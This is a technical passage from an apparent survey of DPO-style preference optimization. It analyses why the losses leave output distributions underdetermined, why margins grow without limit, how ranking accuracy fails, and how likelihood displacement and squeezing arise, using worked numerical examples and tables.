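| C (bad, dispreferred) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| D (bad, unlabelled) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| E (bad, unlabelled) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Odds of A to C | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both solutions have an expected loss of 0.56, the lowest possible for this pair. The first model produces a bad output 25% of the time and the second 87% of the time.

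If the labels recorded how raters split, DPO would preserve the original odds between equally good responses. When raters split evenly between A and B, α is 0.5 and the formula's multiplier is 1, so the odds stay at 1.2 to 1. Filtering also preserves these odds.

A strong enough reference model can outweigh the raters' preferences, just as it can outweigh a reward, so the order may still be wrong at the minimum of the loss. A smaller β makes the correction much larger. At β = 0.1, a 75% majority multiplies the reference model's odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. For responses of 100 tokens, this is a difference of only about 0.11 per token in log-probability.

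### How many comparisons would fix the distribution

Enough comparisons would remove the ambiguity. In the five-output example, four ratios (A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E) and the requirement that probabilities sum to one determine all five values. In general, n outputs need at least n − 1 comparisons that link them all, each with a known α strictly between 0 and 1.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove a version of this for a related loss. If every response that the reference model can write has some chance of appearing in a comparison, the loss has a single minimum. They also give a counterexample with three responses, where only the first two are ever compared. Any distribution with the right ratio between those two is then optimal, no matter how much probability it gives the third.

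The situation in the counterexample always arises with language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, while a preference dataset often has only one pair per prompt. The network's shared parameters carry some information from the labelled responses to the others, but the loss itself doesn't specify where the remaining probability should go.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to one part of the loss. They rewrite DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, as a sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it wins. The second penalizes any change, relative to the reference model, in the odds between two responses. Standard DPO in effect computes both terms only on the labelled pairs, although the second uses no labels and could cover any responses. If it covered every response and the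 loss had a minimum, at that minimum the probabilities of B, D and E would all change by the same factor, A's by a larger one and C's by a smaller one. The full calculation is too large to carry out, so their method, PRO, approximates it.

Even a complete set of comparisons determines the distribution only if some set of scores can reproduce those comparisons. The score difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. So if 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the scores imply that 90% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 80%, majorities still favor the order A, B, C, but no set of scores matches all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error. In a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same majority, the best fit gives all three equal scores, so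 their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the reference model.

### When each loss stops pushing

The ideal ratio is finite only when raters disagree. When they all agree (α = 1), it is infinite, and a dataset with one label per pair looks the same as one in which everybody agrees. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two, since a single person's choice is a poor estimate of α. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single rater's label is always unanimous. At β = 1, the true share would multiply the odds by 4, but the single label sets no limit on the multiplier.

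Whether this matters depends on the function that turns a margin into a loss. Gaikwad (2025) compares 33 methods in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* and finds that ten reduce algebraically to DPO. Many of the others differ in the score they compare or in the function they apply to the margin, and these functions stop decreasing at different margins.

SLiC's margin loss, also called a hinge loss, drops to zero once the preferred response leads by a set threshold. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to human preferences with a threshold of 1, so the pairwise term is zero once the preferred response is e (about 2.7) times as probable as the dispreferred one. This comes closest to outranking as defined earlier, since the loss compares raw probabilities and has no effect on pairs whose order is already clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a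 version in TRL, an open-source training library, that compares implicit rewards instead. With a threshold of 1 and β = 0.1, that version's loss reaches zero only when the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰ (about 22,000), whatever they were at the start.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, sets an exact target. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the pair since the start of training, which is DPO's margin divided by β. The loss is

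(h − 1 / (2τ))²

where τ plays the part of β. With τ = 1, the target is 0.5, so the odds of A to C should rise from 1.5 to about 2.5. If they rise further, the loss pulls them back.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) keeps the logistic function but shifts it. The method, ODPO, minimizes −log σ(m − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. A toxic response therefore has to fall further behind the preferred one than a slightly clumsy response does. The gradient still fades as m grows, but the offset delays this.

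The next table shows how strongly four of these losses push A and C apart as their odds grow, with β, τ, the hinge threshold and the offset all set to 1. Each entry is the rate at which the loss falls as the log-odds rise, so a negative entry means the loss pulls the two responses back together. The hinge loss is the version that compares implicit rewards.

| Loss | Odds 1.5 (start) | Odds 2.5 | Odds 11 | Odds 223 |
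|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| ODPO | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 1 | 0 | −3 | −9 |

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also has a target margin, but drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and minimize

−log σ(score of preferred − score of dispreferred − γ)

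Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient's weight falls to one half when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the other's by 0.5. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the preferred one is then e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as probable as the other. Training continues to widen the gap beyond that point, as it does in ODPO. They found that a larger γ improved the model's writing at first and then made it worse.

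None of these changes determines the absolute level of the scores. An offset or a target specifies how far apart two scores should be, so adding the same amount to both leaves the pairwise term unchanged. In SimPO, that amount is added to each response's average log-probability per token. SLiC is a partial exception because it adds a language-modelling loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on problems with two to four possible outputs and no language model. When there are two outputs, the reference is uniform and one output always wins, DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 1 at every τ. IPO's gives it 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, so τ controls how far the policy moves from the reference. When one of three outputs had never won a comparison, DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ. They expect this to be common in real data, where most responses appear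 in only one or two comparisons.

With a fixed target, more evidence for the same order can shrink the gap between responses, a drawback that Fisch, Zayats and colleagues identify in work described below. Suppose the labels rank A above B and B above C, and IPO's target gap for each pair is 1. The fitted gap between A and C is then 2. Adding a label that ranks A above C, which agrees with the other two, reduces that gap to 4/3 because the new pair also has a target of 1.

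Experiments on language models don't show that a loss with a stopping point works better. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method on the same data. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own and corrects for length. The win rate was 8.4% before preference training, 10.9% with SLiC, 11.8% with IPO, 15.1% with DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. But SLiC beat DPO by 18.9% to 16.3% on another benchmark, with a version of Mistral that was already instruction-tuned. These methods also differ in their scores and extra terms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stopping.

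The evidence that comparing responses helps at all is stronger. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a ranking model preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone raised the win rate from 45% to 52%, while SLiC on the human-labelled pairs raised it to 83%. The ranking model had learned from the same preference data, which may have inflated the result. But in a test with 100 posts, human raters chose a SLiC model's summary as the best of four 73% of the time. The loss did not control length. On the human-labelled pairs, summaries kept growing even as the loss fell, and the researchers had to pick a checkpoint from before they became too long.

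### Rankings of more than two responses

Some datasets rank several responses to each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by filling the ranking from the top, choosing each response with a probability proportional to its exponentiated score among those that remain:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)) · exp(s_B) / (exp(s_B) + exp(s_C))

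When the three scores are equal, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. A listwise loss is the negative logarithm of the observed ranking's probability, with DPO's implicit rewards as the scores. That probability approaches 1 only as both gaps between adjacent scores grow without limit, so training on this loss never stops widening them either. Adding a constant to all three scores still doesn't change the loss. If A and B are equally good, training on a full ranking also keeps widening the gap between their scores.

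*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem with partial orders. It ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. The loss adds up the probabilities of all full rankings that agree with these comparisons. If A and B both beat C and neither beats the other, the sum includes both rankings, A > B > C and B > A > C. With a single pair, the loss is the same as the DPO loss.

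In all 15 runs of a small programming task with 60 tests, this method reached a 90% chance of passing every test, after about 100,000 sampled programs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the fraction of tests passed reached that level in 7 of 15 runs within 512,000 programs, and it never did when it rewarded only passing every test. A partial order that places every acceptable output above every unacceptable one would push the probability of unacceptable outputs towards zero, as filtering does. It would not preserve the relative probabilities of the acceptable outputs, because once the unacceptable ones are far enough below them, any split of probability between acceptable outputs A and B gives the same loss.

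### Margins that grow without limit

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability separately. Under these assumptions, every pair's margin goes to infinity as the loss approaches its lowest value. To get there, a model only has to lower the probabilities of all the dispreferred responses to zero and keep those of the preferred responses above zero. In the five-output example, a model could give C a probability of 0, A 0.001 and D 0.9. The parameter β affects how quickly training gets to such a point, but the margin has no limit at any value of β.

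Because the gradient fades, the margin grows slowly. With independent logits and β = 1, raising A's margin over C from 0 to 5 takes about 75 steps of size 1, and raising it to 10 takes about 11,000. Developers stop training long before the margin is infinite, so the length of training partly determines the margin's final size, which β was supposed to control.

RLHF uses the same kind of labels but seems less prone to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is because it trains a separate reward model. Developers regularize this model, so it gives finite rewards even when the labels for a pair are unanimous, and the KL penalty can then keep the language model near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model.

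Fisch and colleagues put the reward model back without returning to reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model r to the preference data, and then train the language model to match its reward differences:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · h)²

Here h is again the change in the pair's log-odds since the start of training. If A's reward exceeds C's by 1 and β = 1, the odds should rise from 1.5 to 4.1 and stay there. This "reward distillation" needs no preference labels at the second stage, so developers can use any number of unlabelled pairs and score each response once in advance. If r is the true reward and the pairs cover every possible response, minimizing the loss provably gives the KL-regularized optimum. With fewer pairs, the loss still constrains only differences between responses' log-probabilities.

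A more cautious version uses several reward models and adds a penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit as the probability of any response the reference model can write approaches zero. The penalty keeps A from disappearing, but it also protects C, D and E, which is a disadvantage for a developer who wants to filter them out.

The experiments used summarization data in which the researchers controlled how often the longer summary won. A separate reward model that favoured longer summaries evaluated the outputs. When shorter summaries won at least half of the training comparisons, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of reward models generally did best. Adding only the KL penalty to DPO gave no benefit over distillation. The gain was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where the ensemble version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared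 with 64.2% for DPO. The researchers chose checkpoints and settings on validation data, which probably helped DPO avoid its worst solutions.

Because the push never ends, DPO can also end up rejecting responses that only had to be outranked. Outranking requires only that A be more probable than C, but the logistic loss with a single label keeps lowering C relative to A long after that. It does this to any response that lost a comparison, whether or not the response was bad, and leaves alone bad responses that were never compared. Suppose the only label in the five-output example is A over B, because one rater liked A's style. With independent logits and β = 1, by the time the margin reaches 5, A has a probability of 0.89 and B, which is just as good, has 0.005. C, which is bad but appears in no comparison, still has 0.05. IPO with τ = 1 would stop with B at 0.19. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the dispreferred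 responses were safe, so most of the responses that DPO pushes down in this way are safe.

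## How often trained models rank responses correctly

DPO often fails to put the two responses in a pair in the right order, even though it never stops widening the margin on the pair. Chen and colleagues, whose definition of ranking accuracy appeared earlier, found in 2024 that most preference-tuned models ranked responses little better than chance, or worse.

### Two ways to count a correct pair

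Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two responses. Reward accuracy compares DPO's implicit rewards, so it depends only on how the odds have changed from the reference model, as does the measure from Wills and colleagues.

Ranking by probability and ranking by implicit reward can disagree. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05 and the dispreferred one 0.50, and training changes these to 0.10 and 0.40. The odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one have risen from 0.1 to 0.25, so the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, but the dispreferred response is still four times as probable. Conversely, if A fell from 0.30 to 0.25 in the five-output example and C stayed at 0.20, A would still rank first but have a lower implicit reward than C.

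Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because responses are sampled from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which, after DPO, the ordering by the model's own probabilities agreed with the ordering by that ratio only about half the time.

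### Results on open models

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on samples of 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Four of the models had gone through DPO or RLHF: Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. They scored below 60% on most datasets. The exception was a synthetic dataset, where they scored 75% to 80%. On the HH-RLHF test set they scored between 46.1% and 46.7%, while GPT-2, a much older model with no preference training, scored 46.0%. DPO had made almost no difference on that test set, moving Zephyr from 46.2% to 46.5% and Tulu 2 from 46.7% to 46.1%.

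Length helps explain the scores below 50%. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability. If every token has a probability of one half, a preferred response of 120 tokens is about a million times less probable than a dispreferred one of 100 tokens. Ranking responses by average log-probability per token instead raises the four models' scores on HH-RLHF to between 50.9% and 52.5%. Chen and colleagues report both sets of scores, but caution that the second may mean little in practice because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities.

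They also compared the models' accuracy with the ideal accuracy, which they calculated from the formula for the odds that perfect training would produce. The formula requires the share of raters who preferred each response, so they used a validation set from AlpacaFarm with several human votes per pair. Since they did not know every model's β, they tried five values between 0.01 and 10. The table gives the median ideal accuracy across these values.

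| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Length-normalized accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 percentage points, for Gemma with length normalization, to 59, for Llama without it. They probably overstate how badly training failed, because the ideal assumes perfect training on these pairs, which the models may never have seen. The ideal also treats a unanimous vote of four raters as a majority of about 99.9%, but four votes are too few to establish that.

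A second experiment avoids the first of these problems by measuring accuracy on the training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, and tracked 1,000 of the pairs through training. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because margins had widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

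### The loss a pair has to reach

A short theorem from the same work explains how the loss can fall without correcting the order. Let c be the reference model's log-odds for the wrong response, log(π_ref(dispreferred | x) / π_ref(preferred | x)). It is positive when the reference model has the pair in the wrong order. Let u be the trained model's log-odds for the right response, log(π(preferred | x) / π(dispreferred | x)). The DPO loss for the pair is then

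−log σ(β(u + c))

The theorem states that the model ranks the pair correctly exactly when this loss is at most −log σ(βc). The ranking is correct when u is at least 0. Since the loss always falls as u rises and equals −log σ(βc) at u = 0, it is at most that value exactly when u is at least 0.

At the start of training, u equals −c and the loss is 0.693 for every pair. The next table shows how far the loss has to fall when β = 0.1. Its step counts assume steps of size 1 and logits that move independently.

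| c | Reference odds for the wrong response | Threshold loss | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.644 | about 10 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | about 140 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | about 7,600 |

A model with a loss of 0.4 on a pair of responses therefore ranks them correctly when c is 1 but incorrectly when c is 10. A smaller β makes the threshold easier to reach, but it also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. At β = 0.01, the threshold for c = 50 is 0.474.

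Real pairs can be far more extreme. In one HH-RLHF example, the preferred response is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN, and the dispreferred response is "You're welcome." For Pythia, c was 457.6, so with β = 0.1 the threshold would be about 10⁻²⁰. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, well above the starting value, so training had moved the pair further in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones, which generally had clearer labels.

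IPO has a stricter limit, because its loss is lowest when the log-odds rise by exactly 1 / (2τ). If c is larger than that, a model with zero loss still ranks the pair incorrectly. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, which is too small to correct a pair with c = 10. DPO would correct it if training continued for long enough.

That assumes the model can adjust the pair freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three outputs and a model with only one parameter. DPO's solution gave the best output the lowest probability, 0.21, and lowered the average reward. When every pair had the same number of comparisons, DPO raised the average reward. When a model is too constrained to fit every pair, the number of comparisons for each pair affects which ones it gets wrong.

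Yuan and colleagues call it "premature satisfaction" when DPO's gradient fades while the order is still wrong. Suppose β = 1 and training has reduced the log-odds of the wrong response over the preferred one from 3 to 1. The wrong response is still 2.7 times as probable, but the gradient's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Their method, HyPO, replaces c with zero in the loss whenever c is positive. This makes the threshold 0.693 for all such pairs and raises the weight in this example to 0.73.

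With otherwise identical settings, Llama 3 8B ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly after HyPO and 55.9% after DPO. A better reference model would not remove the problem, since even a Llama model that had already gone through SimPO incorrectly ranked about 45% of the training pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. When the label is wrong and the reference model is right, however, HyPO pushes harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

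### Ranking accuracy and the quality of responses

Developers judge a model by its win rate more often than by its ranking accuracy. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. Chen and colleagues measured both as they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, using a GPT-4 judge and 500 responses. Both rose early in training. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving.

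To study this further, they multiplied the reference term by a number γ:

−log σ(β(u + γc))

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. A smaller γ makes wrongly ranked pairs easier to correct. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss must fall below 0.127 at γ = 2, 0.313 at γ = 1 and 0.693 at γ = 0 for the pair to be ranked correctly. In one experiment, models were trained at nine values of γ from 0 to 2, and the distance their parameters had moved was measured. When γ was 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Among models that had moved far from the reference, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate.

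Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability the model gained in its initial training. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this damage because it tests the model only on responses supplied to it. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that even when all the training pairs come from the reference model, the DPO loss can fall while the model shifts to a much worse response outside the pairs.

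Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because many preference methods aim to improve it, but they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. Their evidence on win rates is limited to one 2.8-billion-parameter model and one dataset.

Later results do not settle whether correcting wrong pairs leads to better responses. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, propose a loss that adds a larger margin for poorly ranked pairs. As they increased its β on Llama 3 8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose, peaked near β = 3 and then fell. *FocalPO* (2025) gives wrong pairs less weight, the opposite of AMaPO and HyPO, and also improves on DPO. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO, 27.2% with FocalPO and 34.7% with HyPO. HyPO also benefited from a stronger reference model and an added offset, so the comparison doesn't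 isolate the effect of correcting wrong pairs.

### Newer models and unfamiliar responses

Deng and colleagues also tested DPO versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses separately from their quality. Average accuracy was between 53% and 56%, but it depended heavily on style. The models ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style.

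On UltraFeedback pairs like those in training, the same models scored between 65% and 82%. When both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were new, the trained models scored between 60% and 73%, even though these test pairs contrasted the best and worst of several responses. SimPO scored higher in most of these tests, but Deng and colleagues treat SimPO's average log-probability per token as interchangeable with raw probability, and the two can rank responses of different lengths differently.

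Reward accuracy has its own problems with unfamiliar responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, with the same six starting language models and the same loss.

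| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

In a simpler test, models were trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

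The proposed explanation is that an explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of a response, so responses with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. Two words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so training that raises one can lower the other, even if they are synonyms. If each response is a single token and only the model's last layer is trained, a DPO step changes only the weights of the preferred and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy at ranking them stays at 50%.

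*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of reward models across diverse preferences, also found that an implicit reward performed weakly. The implicit reward from Tulu 3 8B DPO ordered 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model. The two models had different training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of reward type alone.

A model can also have high reward accuracy and still fail to generate any good responses. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The preferred responses were valid routes and the dispreferred ones were invalid. The implicit reward ordered 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model did not generate a single valid route. In their theory, this can happen because the implicit reward can separate all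 the right answers from all the wrong ones by a margin δ while the total probability of right answers grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ / β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so right answers that start with a total probability of 10⁻²⁰ could end with no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

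## Why the preferred response can lose probability

The DPO loss constrains only a ratio, so it can keep falling while both responses in a pair become less probable. Several research groups have seen this during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a decrease during training in both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Displacement is a separate problem from wrong ranking. In their experiments, the preferred response usually stayed more probable than the dispreferred one while the probabilities of both fell.

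Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability instead are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Suppose training on A over C in the five-output example lowers A to 0.20 and C to 0.05:

| Output | Start | Benign | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, preferred) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B (good, unlabelled) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C (bad, dispreferred) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
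| D (bad, unlabelled) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| E (bad, unlabelled) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total on bad outputs | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.32 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the loss which one has happened.

Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. But in mathematics, only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. Earlier studies found that mathematics and reasoning scores dropped after DPO, and Razin and colleagues count these drops as instances of catastrophic displacement.

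The loss permits displacement, but this doesn't explain why training would lower the preferred response's probability, since every DPO update includes a direct push to raise it.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland look for the cause in the other half of the update, which pushes the dispreferred response down. This is the gradient ascent described earlier. It raises every other output's logit in proportion to that output's probability, so the most probable of these outputs gets the largest increase.

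Suppose training pushes down E, the least likely of the five outputs, with a step of size 2. E's logit falls by 1.8, while A's rises by 0.6, B's by 0.5, C's by 0.4 and D's by 0.3. The softmax multiplies each probability by the exponential of the change in its logit and divides by the new total, 1.476. An output therefore gains probability only if its logit rose by more than log 1.476, or 0.39. D's logit rose by only 0.3, so D loses probability even though it was not labeled.

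| Output | Start | After one step on E | After two steps on E | After one step on A instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.370 | 0.444 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.372 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.269 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.103 | 0.183 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.110 |

If E had disappeared and the others had kept their proportions, D would have risen to about 0.167. Instead, D also loses probability, and more than two thirds of what D and E lose goes to A. Ren and Sutherland call this shift towards the output that was already most likely the squeezing effect.

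The second step shows why the effect is worse when the target is unlikely. E has only 0.011 left to lose, but A gains another 0.074, mostly from C and D. Pushing down a probable output has a milder effect on the rest. When the target is A, all four other outputs gain.

For very small steps, an output other than the target gains only if its probability is above

Σⱼ πⱼ² − π_target

This threshold is higher when the target is unlikely or when a few outputs hold most of the probability, which makes the sum of squares large. At the start, the threshold for pushing down E is 0.125, and a tiny step would have raised D slightly. After the first step of size 2, the threshold is 0.26, and only A and B are above it.

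A more peaked example has five outputs with probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Pushing down the last one with a step of size 2 raises the first to 0.98 and cuts each of the middle three by about four fifths. If the preferred response is one of those three, the downward push removes most of its probability.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier that outputs one label, the target's probability always falls and that of the most probable other label always rises. They describe the rest of the squeezing effect as general trends. Both conditions that make squeezing worse are common in preference training. Language models usually predict many of their next tokens with high confidence, and the responses in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, so the model in training may assign them low probability. The model's own responses tend to be more probable,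 which is one proposed reason why DPO works better on them.

### What happens to other responses during DPO

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models. They took 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses, and then ran DPO on the same pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that never appeared in training, including paraphrases of both labelled responses and random strings of words.

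During DPO, every tracked type of response lost probability. Their speeds differed much as one would expect from the direct pushes. The dispreferred response fell faster than its paraphrases, and the preferred response fell more slowly than its paraphrases. Paraphrases of the preferred response also fell more slowly than paraphrases of the dispreferred one, so the model was still learning to separate the two kinds of paraphrase.

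To find where the probability had gone, the researchers fed the model the preferred response one token at a time and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). The log-probability of the preferred response had risen less during fine-tuning, from about −130 to −90, even though fine-tuning directly increases it.

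This is good evidence that the model's next-token distributions became more peaked. It doesn't show which response gained probability, because the most likely token can change during training, and the most likely tokens may not form sensible text when joined together. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, reports that the same measure also rose when the preceding text was random words, so the concentration was not limited to contexts in the training data.

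Two further observations fit the squeezing account. The preferred response lost more probability during DPO if the model had been fine-tuned more beforehand, and other responses lost probability more slowly if fine-tuning had first made the dispreferred responses more probable. The next section covers a remedy based on the second finding.

The theory behind these experiments assumes that the relative influence of one training example on others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this in their own settings, but they leave to future work a more detailed analysis of whole responses when training raises some probabilities and lowers others at the same time.

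### Whether the upward push cancels the squeeze

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. If the preferred and dispreferred responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt, DPO raises the preferred token and lowers the dispreferred one in the same distribution. With independent logits, the two effects cancel in every other token's logit, as in the earlier DPO step on A and C, so the preferred token must gain probability.

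Razin and colleagues prove the same result for the simple model in which Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect. In that model, training adjusts only the final layer, and the preferred response never loses probability.

Ren concedes the point in the thesis but argues that the cancellation occurs only where the two responses share a context. Once the responses differ by a token, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding texts. The downward push then squeezes a distribution that has no upward push to offset it. Long responses contain many such positions, and parameters shared between contexts can spread the effect from one context to another.

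A small experiment supports this argument. Ren built a model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and a fixed random vector for each preceding token. Training on randomly generated sequences with only upward pushes made the model's distributions flatter. When Ren added equally strong downward pushes on other random sequences, the distributions became clearly more peaked.

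The experiment shows that paired pushes need not cancel over a sequence. It doesn't show how much of the displacement in a large language model comes from squeezing, since the sequences had no meaning and the vectors stayed fixed. Ren's account also relies on many dispreferred responses across the dataset jointly lowering a preferred response's probability, so it can't explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues also observed with only one pair of single-token responses.

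### How similar tokens fall together

Razin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a language model computes its logits. The model turns the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden embedding h. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W_v. The token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_v, h⟩, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The logit is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

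For two single-token responses, the softmax total cancels from the log-odds, which leaves

log(π_pref / π_dis) = ⟨W_pref − W_dis, h⟩

A training step that increases this quantity moves h in the direction W_pref − W_dis, moves W_pref towards h, and moves W_dis away from h. The changes to W_pref and W_dis are specific to the labelled tokens, but the change to h alters every logit in the vocabulary. The simple model in which displacement was impossible did not include the change to h.

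An invented example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows the consequence. "No" is labeled as preferred to "Never", and h starts at (0.1, 1). The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (−2, 2), so a step of size 0.05 on the log-odds moves h to (0, 1.1).

| Token | Unembedding at the start | Starting probability | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (4, 2) | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
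| Never (dispreferred) | (6, 0) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes (unlabelled) | (−4, 2) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 6 to 10 and then to 17. The loss depends only on these odds, so training succeeds by that measure. But "No" loses almost half its probability, and most of the gain goes to "Yes", which means the opposite. One can read the first coordinate as how negative a word's meaning is. "No" and "Never" are both negative, but "Never" is more so. Moving h away from "Never" therefore makes it less negative in meaning, which lowers the probability of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

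Under squeezing, "No" would have gained probability, because it was the most probable token at the start. Here a different token gains, and the direction of the unembeddings determines which one.

### The theorem for single tokens

Razin and colleagues derive the exact rate at which the preferred token's log-probability changes. Up to a positive factor, it is the sum of three terms that are never negative,

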